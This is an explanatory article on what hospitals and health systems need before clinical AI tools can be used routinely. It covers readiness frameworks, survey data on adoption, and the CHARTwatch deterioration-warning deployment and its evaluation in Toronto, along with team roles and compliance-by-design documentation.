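# AI readiness in health systems: what institutions must change to bring AI tools into routine clinical care

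## What readiness means and how far health systems have got

AI readiness in health care is the ability of a hospital, a clinic group or a whole health service to bring an AI tool into everyday patient care and keep it working there. Many tools that perform well on stored patient records never reach everyday care, or disappoint when they do. The software is sometimes at fault, but often the problem is in the organisation. For example, no committee may have the authority to approve the tool, or its alerts may reach a ward at night when nobody is free to answer them.

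Most of these tools are clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician information about a particular patient, such as a risk score, a marked image or a suggested diagnosis. The clinician still decides what to do. Hospitals have used statistical models this way for decades and have started using language models in the last few years.

### Three kinds of decision support

One kind of AI tool computes a risk score from the patient's record. The clinician sees a number that rises or falls as new data come in. BEACON, for instance, estimates a patient's risk of circulatory or respiratory failure from measurements that include laboratory results. *A global log for medical AI* (2025), which describes MedLog, a system for recording what medical AI models do in use, includes an analysis of BEACON's behaviour after deployment.

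Other tools analyse medical images such as X-rays and scans. They mark areas that look suspicious and may move an urgent case up the radiologist's queue. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 55% of American hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025.

The newest kind of tool is a language model that comments on a consultation. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a study in real clinics of a model that commented on history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment. Raters looked for clinical errors in visits with and without the tool. Treatment errors were 17% less common with the tool in low-acuity cases and about 10% less common in medium-acuity cases. The estimate for high-acuity cases was also about 10%, but its margin of error ranged from a small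 harm to a sizeable benefit, so the study does not establish whether the tool improved treatment for the sickest patients.

### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

Someone has to decide how high a risk score must be before the tool sends an alert. This cut-off is called the alert threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients who have the condition, or are about to develop it, whom the tool flags at that threshold. Specificity is the share of all other patients whom it does not flag.

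Suppose a hospital runs a deterioration score on 1,000 inpatients, 50 of whom will deteriorate. With a sensitivity of 80%, the tool flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. With a specificity of 90%, it correctly gives no alert for 855 of the other 950 and raises a false alarm for 95. Staff get 135 alerts, 40 of which (about 30%) are correct. This share is the positive predictive value, and it is probably the figure nurses notice first. A lower alert threshold would catch some of the 10 missed patients but cause more false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse.

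In a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so roughly one alert in thirteen is correct. This is one reason a good result in the developer's hospital does little to predict what the tool will be like to work with elsewhere.

Averages also hide differences between groups of patients. In the BEACON analysis in *A global log for medical AI*, the model scored 0.87 among men and 0.81 among women for circulatory failure. A score of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

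A tool's performance can also drift, meaning that it changes over time because patients, data or practice have changed. For example, the hospital may open a transplant unit, the laboratory may replace a test, or doctors may start treating patients earlier, perhaps because of the tool's own alerts. A tool that passed every check before launch can therefore be wrong for the hospital two years later.

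### From design to withdrawal

A tool passes through eight stages as it enters daily use and is later withdrawn. "Developer" here means whoever builds the tool, whether a company or the hospital, and "deployer" means the organisation that puts it into use on patients.

| Stage | Who acts | What should come out |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer, ideally with clinicians | A tool with a stated purpose and results on stored data |
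| Authorisation | The regulator, where device law covers the tool | Permission to market it for a stated use |
| Selection | The deployer's clinical, technical, legal and purchasing staff | A decision to take it or not, and a named owner |
| Local validation | The deployer's analysts | Performance figures for the hospital's own patients |
| Silent trial | The deployer's technical staff and analysts | Proof that the tool works on live data, with its output hidden from clinicians |
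| Limited launch | Staff on one ward or in one clinic, with a project team watching | Evidence of what people do with the output |
| Routine use | Clinicians, the named owner and whoever monitors the tool | Regular checks and reports of problems |
| Withdrawal | The deployer, sometimes on notice from the developer or regulator | A planned switch-off, with something in the tool's place |

The stages are less orderly in practice. A hospital that builds its own tool merges design with selection, some software falls outside device law, and an update can mean that a tool already in routine use needs local validation again. Much of the work falls to the deployer. The developer and the regulator do most of theirs in the first two stages, before the hospital has used the tool with any patients.

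BEACON shows why testing on stored data and running on live data are separate steps. Doctors order more blood tests when they are worried, so its developers had foreseen that a model may learn to treat a recent test as a sign of danger and an old one as reassuring. The earlier offline check simulated evenly spaced measurements and found only a minor effect. But it had excluded time points with missing blood pressure or lactate readings as ambiguous, and those are the points at which laboratory data go out of date. On live data the effect was much larger. A patient's score could fall because nobody had sent a new blood sample, and a clinician might well mistake the fall for improvement.

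### Whether the tool is ready, and whether the hospital is

An organisation's readiness for an AI tool is separate from the tool's performance on measures such as sensitivity and specificity. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) calls this institutional alignment readiness and formally defines it as whether the receiving institution has the conditions it needs to "introduce, govern, and sustain a specific machine learning system".

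Legara and colleagues assess readiness for a specific tool at one scale of use, before rollout, whereas other frameworks grade a whole organisation. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, for example, sets out tiers that a health system can use to assess its AI governance in general and choose targets for improvement. A hospital could reach a high tier and still have nobody to read the output of the tool it is about to switch on. Legara and colleagues do not cover the developer's readiness to maintain and retrain the tool, which they think needs a separate framework.

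Their framework has five dimensions. For a hospital that is considering a deterioration score, they would come out roughly like this:

- Institutional and operational compatibility. Someone has the authority to say go, pilot or no-go, staff have had training, and the alert fits the way the ward already works.
- Data ecosystem maturity. The hospital can get at data that represent its own patients, at the scale the tool needs, and has rules for keeping and deleting them.
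- Human oversight capacity. Qualified people are on shift to review an alert, they have clear authority to overrule it, and there is somewhere to send the patient. Without this, human review exists only on paper.
- Fiscal sustainability. The budget covers maintenance and retraining after the pilot money runs out.
- Regulatory alignment readiness. The hospital has settled privacy, consent and the legal basis for sharing data, and patients have a way to contest a result.

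Legara and colleagues sort gaps by how they should affect deployment, without calculating a total score. Some gaps block deployment, some limit it to a pilot, and some allow it to go ahead under closer watch. Doubt about whether data-sharing is legal might block deployment, while a shortage of trained operators might justify a small pilot with tighter safeguards. The assessment gives one of four verdicts: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. They want a team of technical, compliance and frontline members, plus an outside reviewer, to make the assessment before authorising a pilot and to repeat it at each later stage.

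The framework has had little testing, and none in health care. It comes from two anonymised projects in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who may need referral. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, then spent more than six months negotiating access to additional schools. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulty. It began as a different project, which the team dropped because the data did not exist. Internal reviewers later set conditions on who could see a child's risk score and where staff would refer the child. At the time of writing, neither project had gone beyond a limited pilot.

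These cases make the idea plausible but cannot confirm it, because Legara and colleagues derived the five dimensions by asking what had held these same two projects back. Both projects stalled, and there is no comparison with one that succeeded, whether or not it had gaps. The claim that each dimension is "independently necessary" therefore looks too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with their own view that some gaps need only narrow the rollout. They say that the cases do not validate a measuring instrument, that independent teams should try the framework in other sectors and countries, and that health care may need different or additional dimensions. For now, the framework is best used as a good list of questions, and a high score does not assure a hospital that its deployment will work.

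### What European governments report

Nobody has surveyed health systems with that framework. Existing surveys use cruder questions, but the answers cover some of the same conditions. In the broadest, the World Health Organization's regional office for Europe surveyed its member states in 2024 and 2025, and 50 of the 53 replied. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) gives the main results.

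Countries' use of AI in health care is well ahead of their rules for it. Thirty-two countries (64%) already used AI-assisted diagnostics, mostly in imaging and detection, and half had introduced chatbots for patients. Only four (8%) had a national strategy for AI in health, and seven more were preparing one. Legal uncertainty was the most common obstacle, named by 86% of countries, while 78% named cost. WHO/Europe calls legal uncertainty the "primary" barrier for the 86%, but because 78% also named cost as a major obstacle, it is safer to read both figures as the share of countries that named each problem. Only 8% had liability standards for AI in health, which determine who is responsible for an error.

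There is a similar gap in funding. Twenty-six countries had identified priority areas for AI in health, but only a quarter of countries had set aside funds for them. In Legara and colleagues' terms, many governments report weak regulatory and fiscal readiness for tools that their hospitals have already begun to use.

The 64% is a share of countries, though, so it does not show how many hospitals or patients are involved. A government can presumably answer yes on diagnostics when only a few university hospitals read scans with AI. A newer report, WHO/Europe's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026), focuses on strategy, law, data governance and workforce in the European Union. It draws on the same 2024–2025 survey, so it gives more detail on EU members but no evidence of progress since then.

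### What American hospitals report

In the United States, the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, surveys hospitals about their information technology each year. It sends the survey to chief executives and asks that the person who knows most about the subject fill it in. Using the latest round, which ran from April to October 2025, Richwine and colleagues found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI. They found that 69% used predictive AI, which classifies patients or estimates their risk, and 77% used generative AI, which produces text.

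Analyses of the previous year's data give quite different figures for hospital AI use. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but separated machine learning from older statistical models. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) used another of the association's surveys and counted only hospitals that reported full integration, excluding pilots and tools still being expanded.

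| Analysis | Data from | What counted as use | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 2024 | Predictive AI integrated with the electronic health record | 71% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | The same, machine learning only | 52% |
| Friebel and colleagues | 2024 | Any AI, fully integrated in at least one clinical or operational area | 33% |
| Richwine and colleagues | 2025 | Predictive AI, integrated with the record or not | 69% |
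| Richwine and colleagues | 2025 | Predictive AI integrated with the record | 57% |

The figures in the first and last rows, 71% and 57%, are not comparable enough to show a decline. The 2025 survey worded its questions differently, and Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users. A fair summary is that about seven in ten American hospitals use some predictive model and perhaps a third regard AI as fully part of how they work.

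Fewer hospitals check their models consistently. The most recent figures are from 2024. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, Chang and colleagues found that 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. For all or most models, the shares were 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% in 2023. After launch, 79% did some monitoring and 58% monitored all or most models. Everson and colleagues included hospitals whose models have no link to the patient record and found lower rates, with 66% checking most or all models for accuracy and 53% for bias. A third of the hospitals in their analysis did none of the three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) consistently.

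The hospitals that lag tend to have fewer resources. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The share was 90% among customers of the leading electronic health record vendor and 50% among other hospitals. Richwine and colleagues found that system membership and use of the leading vendor's software were the strongest predictors of adoption in 2025, after adjusting for size, location and finances. Small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to evaluate their models locally. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* links this gap in evaluation to a lack of staff, money and technical infrastructure, which seems the most likely explanation.

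Generative AI has spread much faster. In 2024, 32% of hospitals had integrated it with the patient record, and in 2025, 61% had, mainly because of software that drafts the visit note from a recording of the conversation. Richwine and colleagues suggest that hospitals see such uses as lower-risk and that the tools depend less on well-structured data, so institutions need to do less to adopt them. However, early adopters were not always the hospitals that checked their predictive models most thoroughly. In the 2024 data, 61% of hospitals that consistently did only one of the three checks on these models were already using generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three.

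All of these figures are self-reported, and a bigger sample would not fix the limits this creates. One person, typically the chief information officer, answers for the whole hospital. In 2024, 15% of hospitals using predictive AI answered "don't know" about accuracy checks and 21% did so about bias checks. About half of hospitals did not respond. The researchers weight the answers by size, region and similar traits, but hospitals with better-run AI programmes may be more likely to reply, and weighting cannot correct for that. Some answers are also inconsistent. In the 2025 data, 1,622 hospitals said they used AI to predict inpatients' risks, but only 1,605 said they used predictive AI.

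More seriously, when a hospital answers "yes" to evaluating a tool, the surveys don't record what it did, whether the tool passed, or what happened if it failed. The offline check of BEACON was careful but missed its problem with stale blood tests, and a hospital that had done a similar check could honestly have answered "yes". The surveys also don't cover patient outcomes or the tools that clinicians adopt on their own, which the person completing the survey may not know about. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* cites an American Medical Association survey of 1,183 physicians in which AI use rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, mostly for documentation.

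## Teams of clinicians and engineers

Putting an AI tool into daily use takes both clinical and technical knowledge, which one person seldom has. Clinicians know which warnings would change what they do for a patient, while data scientists and engineers know what the hospital's data can predict and how to keep software running. Many institutions therefore want them on one team that stays together after the launch.

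### What goes wrong when either group works alone

Data scientists working without clinicians may predict an event that nobody can act on. A model that predicts cardiac arrest ten minutes ahead could score very well on stored data but be little use on a ward. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, clinicians asked for warnings of events likely within one to two days. With a much shorter window, they would have had no time to treat the patient, and with a longer one, they would not have known how to respond.

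Engineers may also train a model on data that arrive too late. A stored record looks complete, but it doesn't always show when each entry reached the database. Hospital coders, for example, usually enter diagnosis codes after the patient has gone home. A model that relies on those codes does well in development, but the codes aren't available while the patient is still in the hospital.

Clinicians may ask for a tool that the data cannot support. Muhammad Mamdani was vice-president for data science at Unity Health Toronto, the network that runs St. Michael's. In Informerad's *Unity Health interview part 1 of 3*, he calls finding the right problem perhaps the "foundational challenge". Better processes or more staff would solve many of the problems that people bring, and others lack enough good data. In 20Sense's *Dr. Muhammad Mamdani on AI as a Bridge to Better Care* (2024), he points out that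 a hospital may see only a couple of patients a year with a given rare disease, so building a model would take records from perhaps a hundred hospitals.

### Who does what

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how St. Michael's deployed CHARTwatch, a warning system for ward patients who are likely to die or need intensive care. Most of the examples in this table come from that paper.

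| Role | Main work | Example from CHARTwatch |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical lead | Picks a problem worth solving, decides what should follow an alert, brings colleagues along | The heads of general medicine, intensive care and palliative care championed it |
| Nurse or other frontline user | Explains when and where the information would help | Charge nurses, who run each shift, get the risk list twice a day for assigning nurses to patients |
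| Data scientist | Builds and tests the model | The team kept a fairly simple model that did about as well as more complex ones |
| Software or data engineer | Brings live data to the model and results to staff | A program runs every hour and emails the team if any part fails |
| Informatics specialist | Knows how the record system works and how clinicians use it | One sat on the committee that refined the response to alerts |
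| Project manager | Runs the timetable, rollout and training | At Unity Health, a product management group does this |

One person can fill two roles in a small team, and some teams add an ethicist. A hospital normally has a separate review committee approve the team's work.

### How Unity Health formed its team

The group began as a research unit at St. Michael's with a CA$10 million gift from the Li Ka Shing Foundation. Mamdani told Informerad that building the technical infrastructure took several years. Once the hospital's executives saw results, they moved the group from research into hospital operations. By 2019 the group was represented in senior management. Unity Health Toronto's *Meet Muhammad Mamdani* (2019) introduced the network's first vice-president for data science and advanced analytics.

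The team belongs to the information technology department but runs independently. Mamdani describes five groups within it. Product managers define problems and lead deployments, data engineers build the data pipelines, and data scientists build the models. A design and software group makes the screens that staff see, and the newest group takes the tools to other hospitals and seeks outside funding.

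According to Unity Health Toronto's *AI at Unity Health*, the network has launched more than 50 "artificial intelligence (AI) and analytics tools", not all of which are AI. Unity Health Toronto (2024) credits much of this to "co-creation", in which frontline clinicians and managers drive every project. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from an announcement of an award the team had won, but the history of CHARTwatch largely supports it.

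### CHARTwatch from request to handover

Work started in 2017 on the general internal medicine service, which admits about 4,000 patients a year. A small group of clinicians and data staff first had to choose what to predict, and considered sepsis, kidney injury and readmission, among other events. They took a shortlist to the service's doctors, hospital administrators and three patient and family advisers, and settled on deterioration, meaning death or transfer to intensive care. They also read the charts of ten patients who had deteriorated, to see what an earlier warning might have changed. They finished this stage with a problem that clinicians cared about, confirmation that the data existed, and a target of 10% fewer deaths within a year.

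Clinicians then shaped the model itself. Their main worry was false alarms, and they would accept no more than two for each correct alert, a positive predictive value of about 33%. Antoniou and Mamdani (2021), in *Evaluation of machine learning solutions in medicine*, use this limit as an example of why clinicians should help decide how well a model must perform. One of the hospital's published accounts gives the data scientists' target as 30%, and another gives 40%. At 30%, the model caught half of the deteriorations in past data, which clinicians thought was enough to be useful. A data scientist could not have made this choice alone, because it depends on how many unnecessary bedside visits a ward can handle.

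The team also decided who would receive the result and in what form. Pou-Prom and colleagues list four channels. Doctors and the charge nurse get a page when a patient becomes high-risk, and doctors also see every patient's risk group in the tool they use to hand over patients. Charge nurses get an email before each 12-hour shift so they can assign the sickest patients to experienced nurses and avoid assigning several to one nurse. The palliative care team gets a daily list of patients newly at high risk and asks those patients' doctors whether a consultation would help. Each alert comes with a set response. Mamdani told 20Sense that the medical team has to see the patient within two hours.

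In November 2019 the team began a silent trial, which the pandemic stretched from a planned four months to about nine. They found several faults that a test on stored data would probably have missed:

- The software read "Na", the symbol for sodium, as "NA", its code for a missing value.
- The hospital replaced its troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one. The team had to rescale the results to match what the model had learned.
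- Connections to the databases of medications and nursing notes kept failing. The team removed both sources, and the model did just as well without them.
- COVID-19 moved patients to other units and created new care teams, so the software had to learn again who was a general medicine patient and whom to page.

Engineers could fix the sodium bug by themselves, but they needed laboratory or ward staff to tell them about the new troponin test and the reorganised teams. The group met weekly during this period, with people from general medicine, intensive care, palliative care, informatics and hospital IT.

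The CHARTwatch pilot started in August 2020 with two of the seven medical teams, and the whole service was using the tool by 20 October. A committee of doctors, nurses, an informatics specialist and the lead data scientist met weekly at first and monthly later. To move the tool into regular use, the hospital mostly built it into existing routines. All new nurses on the service learn about it at orientation, as do about 100 resident doctors a year. Staff get a prepared email when the system goes down and another when it is back.

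The technical team remained partly involved after the launch. In March 2022, about 17 months after the full launch, clinicians complained that a few patients were setting off a very large number of alerts, and the team began silencing each patient's alerts after the fifth. A project group that had disbanded at launch could not have made this change. Over the first 19 months, the model's ability to rank patients by risk fell only slightly, from 0.79 in the silent trial to 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

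### Whether CHARTwatch reduced deaths

In the main evaluation, published in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared general medicine patients admitted from November 2020 to June 2022, when CHARTwatch was on, with those admitted from November 2016 to June 2020. As a check, they made the same comparison in the cardiology, respirology and nephrology units, where staff got no alerts. The study covered 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to the comparison units. The main outcome was non-palliative death in hospital, which roughly means an unexpected death.

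| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, all | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| General medicine, at least one alert | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.46–1.02) |
| Comparison units, all | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
| Comparison units, high-risk by the same model | 10.6% | 10.4% | 0.98 (0.60–1.59) |

A relative risk of 0.74 means that deaths were 26% lower after launch, allowing for measured differences between the patients. In absolute terms, there were five fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions, or up to 20 a year on a service of this size. The Skeptics' Guide to Emergency Medicine (2024), a podcast that appraises medical studies, calls this difference "tiny". That seems harsh, because one life saved per 200 admissions would be a very good result for software. The difference is small compared with the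 uncertainty around it, which is a bigger problem. The podcast calculates that the result would lose statistical significance if just seven patients had had a different outcome.

A before-and-after study cannot show that the tool caused the fall in deaths, because other things changed at the same time, in this case partly because of a pandemic. The researchers left out patients with COVID-19 or influenza, but the pandemic also changed wards, care teams and probably the mix of people who came to hospital with other illnesses. To account for such changes, the study included comparison units that went through the same period without the alerts. Deaths in those units also fell slightly, from 2.1% to 1.9%, although Global News' *AI early warning system preventing hospital deaths* reported that none of them showed a difference. The range of uncertainty around that result is wide enough to include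 a fall as big as the one in general medicine.

The fairest test is whether deaths fell more in general medicine than in the comparison units. Verma and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.79, with a range from 0.50 to 1.24. The estimate suggests a benefit, but this test does not establish one, because the data fit anything from a halving of deaths to a rise of about a quarter.

The study counted only non-palliative deaths, which raises another doubt because CHARTwatch sends the palliative care team a list of high-risk patients. If some patients moved to palliative care because of an alert and then died, their deaths may have dropped out of the count without anyone living longer. Earlier palliative care can benefit a dying patient, but that is different from preventing a death.

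Four of the study's authors also invented CHARTwatch and may receive shares in Signal 1, the start-up that acquired it. The guest on the critical podcast was Unity Health's director of AI commercialisation, so the podcast was not fully independent either. The team had considered a randomised trial but calculated that detecting a 10% fall in deaths would take more than 30,000 patients, or more than seven years of admissions.

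*Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* summarises a later evaluation by Colacci and colleagues (2025) of whether CHARTwatch worked equally well for different groups. The model caught a similar share of deteriorations across ages, sexes, neighbourhoods and housing situations, but raised more false alarms among the oldest patients. After launch, staff recorded vital signs more often and gave more antibiotics. Among homeless patients, the share with a new order on whether to attempt resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. The researchers found no significant change in deaths within any single group. They used the same hospital, much the same period and another before-and-after design, so their work adds detail about what staff did differently but doesn't independently confirm that the tool saves lives. They also had no data on how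 clinicians responded to individual alerts.

### The distance between clinical and technical staff

Lanfranchi, Gembillo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 articles published between 2017 and 2024 for *Artificial intelligence adoption in healthcare*. Their review is the broadest recent attempt to find out whether mixed teams work better in general, which one hospital's experience can't show. They argue that a recurring obstacle in these articles is the distance between clinicians and IT specialists, who differ in training, vocabulary and what they count as good evidence. They call closeness between the two groups "knowledge-proximity". Where it is low, engineers build tools that don't fit the work, and clinicians distrust results they can't interpret. Clinicians then use the tools less, so engineers get less of the feedback they need to improve them.

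They recommend permanent arrangements rather than occasional meetings: steering committees of clinicians and engineers, clinicians who work inside the data science team, and joint training. They expect the problem to be worse for risk scores than for imaging tools, because a radiologist can check a marked scan against an established standard, while a ward doctor has no comparable way to check a prediction.

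This account is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Lanfranchi and colleagues searched one database, kept only journals in the top quarter of a citation ranking and did not assess the quality of the studies. They present knowledge-proximity as a way to interpret the literature and leave it to others to test whether it affects adoption. The most direct support they cite is a 2025 interview study in ophthalmology, published after the period their review covers. At least one of their summaries also looks wrong, since they cite "Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making" as evidence of greater resistance to AI, which is nearly the opposite of its title.

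Other research supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is not much stronger. Kamel Rahimi, Pienaar and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System*, list mixed teams and joint design among the factors that help. However, they rated 21 of their 26 studies as poor and deliberately chose case studies of successful projects, so their review cannot show whether failed projects also had mixed teams. Ali, Prikshat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 experts in several countries and concluded that hospitals need to combine technical, clinical and organisational skills, though they note that few of those experts were frontline staff.

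None of this work compares similar hospitals with and without mixed teams. A hospital that can afford such a team can probably also afford better data and more nurses, and either might explain its success. Details like those from CHARTwatch, where a particular person knew something the others needed, are a better argument for mixed teams.

### Other ways to staff the work

A hospital can instead rely on a vendor's staff, who have usually installed the tool before, so it doesn't have to recruit data scientists. But the vendor doesn't know how a given ward works, and it may leave important decisions to the customer. The Deterioration Index from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, does much the same job as CHARTwatch, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted it. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* notes that it was still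 unclear what score should prompt clinicians to act, and that Epic did not report how the model performed by race, age or sex. Edelson (2024) compared six early warning scores across 362,926 patient encounters and found that a free score that uses no AI did significantly better than Epic's. A hospital needs staff who can run such a comparison to know whether its tool performs worse than a free one.

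Vendor staff and hospital clinicians can also work together. North York General, another Toronto hospital, worked with Signal 1 to develop a tool that helps move emergency patients to the right area as space opens up. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that the hospital's nurses and doctors helped design it and that the developers tested it on real emergency department scenarios before launch. The hospital had not yet measured whether waits got shorter.

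In a regional shared service, several hospitals share one technical team or one set of systems. Ontario's government has directed hospitals to share record systems, and Sinai Health is adopting Unity Health's version of Epic's software. Engineers could then connect a tool once for both organisations. An AI team needs more than a shared record system, however. A regional data scientist who covers ten hospitals will rarely hear that one of them has changed its troponin test, so each hospital still needs someone whose job is to report such changes.

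Clinicians sometimes build tools themselves, and AI coding assistants have made this much easier. Such a tool starts from a real problem and can be running within days, but it is hard to maintain. A tool like CHARTwatch needs a program that runs every hour, a warning when it fails, a fallback when data are missing, and training for each new group of doctors, which is a lot for one physician to manage between shifts. If that physician leaves, the ward may go on relying on software that nobody understands. The team should probably treat a clinician's own tool as a prototype and use it to decide what is worth building properly.

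An in-house team costs the most, but it is the first to learn of local changes and can act on them. It is likely to be the best choice for a hospital that plans to run many tools. Pairing a vendor's engineers with the hospital's clinicians looks like better value for one or two tools.

### Whether only rich hospitals can do this

The Toronto example may not apply to hospitals with less money. Unity Health had a CA$10 million gift, several years to build its infrastructure, and close ties to a university. Other hospitals with well-known tools of their own, such as Duke with Sepsis Watch, are also large academic centres. Mamdani told Informerad that a hospital which innovates must be willing to "accept (and pay for) failure", and few small hospitals can. The lag among small, rural and independent hospitals in the American surveys is consistent with this.

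The team may save enough money to cover its own cost. Unity Health Toronto (2024) reports saving about $1 million a year with a tool that predicts staff absences, which lets managers plan cover and hire fewer agency workers. This figure comes from the network's own analysis of a single administrative tool, and without the team's yearly cost, it doesn't show whether the team as a whole saves money. A small hospital would save less because it has fewer shifts to fill.

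Another reply is that poorer hospitals can adopt the tools that rich ones develop. Hospital News' *Innovating care experience with artificial intelligence* describes how St. Joseph's, a community teaching hospital, introduced CHARTwatch with help from Signal 1. But St. Joseph's belongs to Unity Health and can call on the same central team, so its experience shows that a tool can move within a network and is not good evidence about a rural hospital without one.

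Training can also spread the skills. The Health AI Academy, which Unity Health set up with Signal 1 and the consultancy KPMG, teaches health professionals across Canada how to develop, buy and introduce AI. Unity Health Toronto's *Empowering Canada’s health leaders for the AI era* (2025) reports that the first group finished in November 2025. Such a course can help a hospital buy AI more wisely, although Signal 1 itself sells AI to hospitals. Nurses and doctors would also need time for the work afterwards, which a course cannot provide.

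Pooling looks the most promising, partly because money alone doesn't give a hospital enough patients to test whether a tool works. St. Michael's had more than 13,000 admissions in its study and still couldn't settle whether CHARTwatch prevents deaths. A hospital with a tenth as many patients couldn't answer such a question alone, but a group of hospitals can. Unity Health Toronto's *Healthcare leaders from across Canada gather at St. Michael’s Hospital for launch* describes a trial of a tool that predicts delirium, with 15,000 patients in 13 hospitals, and Temerty Medicine, the University of Toronto's medical faculty, confirms that it is randomised. The event launched Vital, a CA$210 million platform that will at first connect near-real-time data from 160 hospitals.

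Small hospitals can therefore borrow much of the technical expertise, but they need clinicians on site to decide how staff will respond to an overnight alert and to notice when the tool no longer fits the ward. For a single purchased tool, the team might be a doctor and a senior nurse with a few protected hours a week, plus a named engineer elsewhere whom they can call. This costs far less than Unity Health's five groups, but it still takes paid clinical time, which small hospitals find hard to spare.

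## Designing for ethical and legal compliance from the start

Developers of an AI tool make ethical and legal choices long before a committee or regulator sees their work. They decide whose records to use, what to predict and who will see the result, and some of these choices are hard to undo. Compliance by design means working out what ethics and law require during development and building the tool to meet those requirements.

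*High-reward, high-risk technologies* (Corfmat, Martineau and Régis, 2025) describes law as the minimum everyone must respect and ethics as reflection on whether one should do what the law allows. For example, the law might let a hospital train a model on ten years of patient records, but the team would still have to ask whether patients would expect their records to be used this way.

The Coalition for Health AI notes in its draft *Responsible AI Guide* (2024) that governments and other organisations have issued more than 200 sets of AI guidelines, most of which are never applied in everyday work. An engineer can't work out what to put on the screen from general advice such as "be transparent".

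### From a principle to a record

For each principle, a team can write a requirement specific enough that a tool could fail it, build a feature or control to meet the requirement, test whether that feature or control works, and keep a record that a reviewer can inspect. Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, argue that such specifications can guide design before launch and serve as review criteria afterwards.

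Suppose a hospital is building a tool that warns emergency nurses when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. The details below are invented.

| Principle | Requirement | Feature or control | Test | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The tool reads only the data it needs, and only staff treating the patient see the score | It reads 25 fields, limits access by role and logs every view | Remove each field and see whether accuracy falls; try to open a score from an unauthorised account | A reason for each field, and the results of the access test |
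| Fairness | The share of sepsis cases caught differs by no more than five percentage points between groups | A definition of sepsis that doesn't depend on whether a doctor suspected it | Compare missed cases and false alarms by age, sex, ethnicity and language | Results with the number of patients in each group, and the name of whoever accepted any gap |
| Transparency | A nurse can see what raised the score and when it is unreliable | The screen shows the main readings and their age, or "not enough data" | Show nurses past cases and ask them to explain the score | Model documentation, and the nurses' mistakes |
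| Human oversight | A clinician decides on treatment and can overrule the tool | The alert goes to a named nurse, and the tool cannot order drugs | Run a simulated night shift and time the responses | A log of alerts, responses and overrides |

Corfmat and colleagues point out that many privacy laws limit organisations to the data they need, but developers of deep learning models often can't tell in advance which data those are. The team could use a broad set of data in a secure environment, then limit the live tool to the fields that improve it. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, as CHARTwatch's performance without medication data and nursing notes suggests.

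The definition of sepsis affects fairness at least as much as the test does. Engineers might count a patient as septic if a doctor ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, because orders are easy to find in the record. Patients whose sepsis the doctors missed would then count as healthy, and the model would learn to miss similar patients. The test is also less reliable for small groups. If a group has only 20 septic patients and the tool catches 16, the true share it catches could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide a range to judge whether the tool meets a five-point limit.

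The transparency feature needs a technical check as well as the nurses' opinion. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends testing an explanation by removing the readings it marks as important. If the score hardly changes, the explanation is plausible but wrong. The paper also recommends that developers test how a model behaves when data are missing, and have it withhold predictions that are too uncertain. In the sepsis tool, this would stop a patient from looking safe only because nobody had ordered a blood test.

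Software can enforce some of these requirements but not all. *Compliance with Clinical Guidelines and AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Pardoux and Kerasidou, 2025) cites a strict definition under which a system complies by design only if it cannot break the rules. Access controls can come close to meeting that definition. Software cannot fully enforce human oversight, because it can leave the treatment decision to a doctor but cannot make the doctor think about it.

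### The documents and who completes them

Much of the record goes into a few standard documents. Which ones are compulsory depends on the country and the tool.

| Document | Main contents | Who normally completes it |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | What personal data the project uses and why, the risks to patients and how to reduce them | The hospital, with its data protection officer; an outside developer supplies technical details |
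| Algorithmic or fundamental rights impact assessment | Who the tool could affect, how it could harm them or treat them unequally, who oversees it and how people can complain | The organisation that will use the tool |
| Subgroup test report | Errors for each patient group, with the number of patients | The developer first, then the hospital on its own patients |
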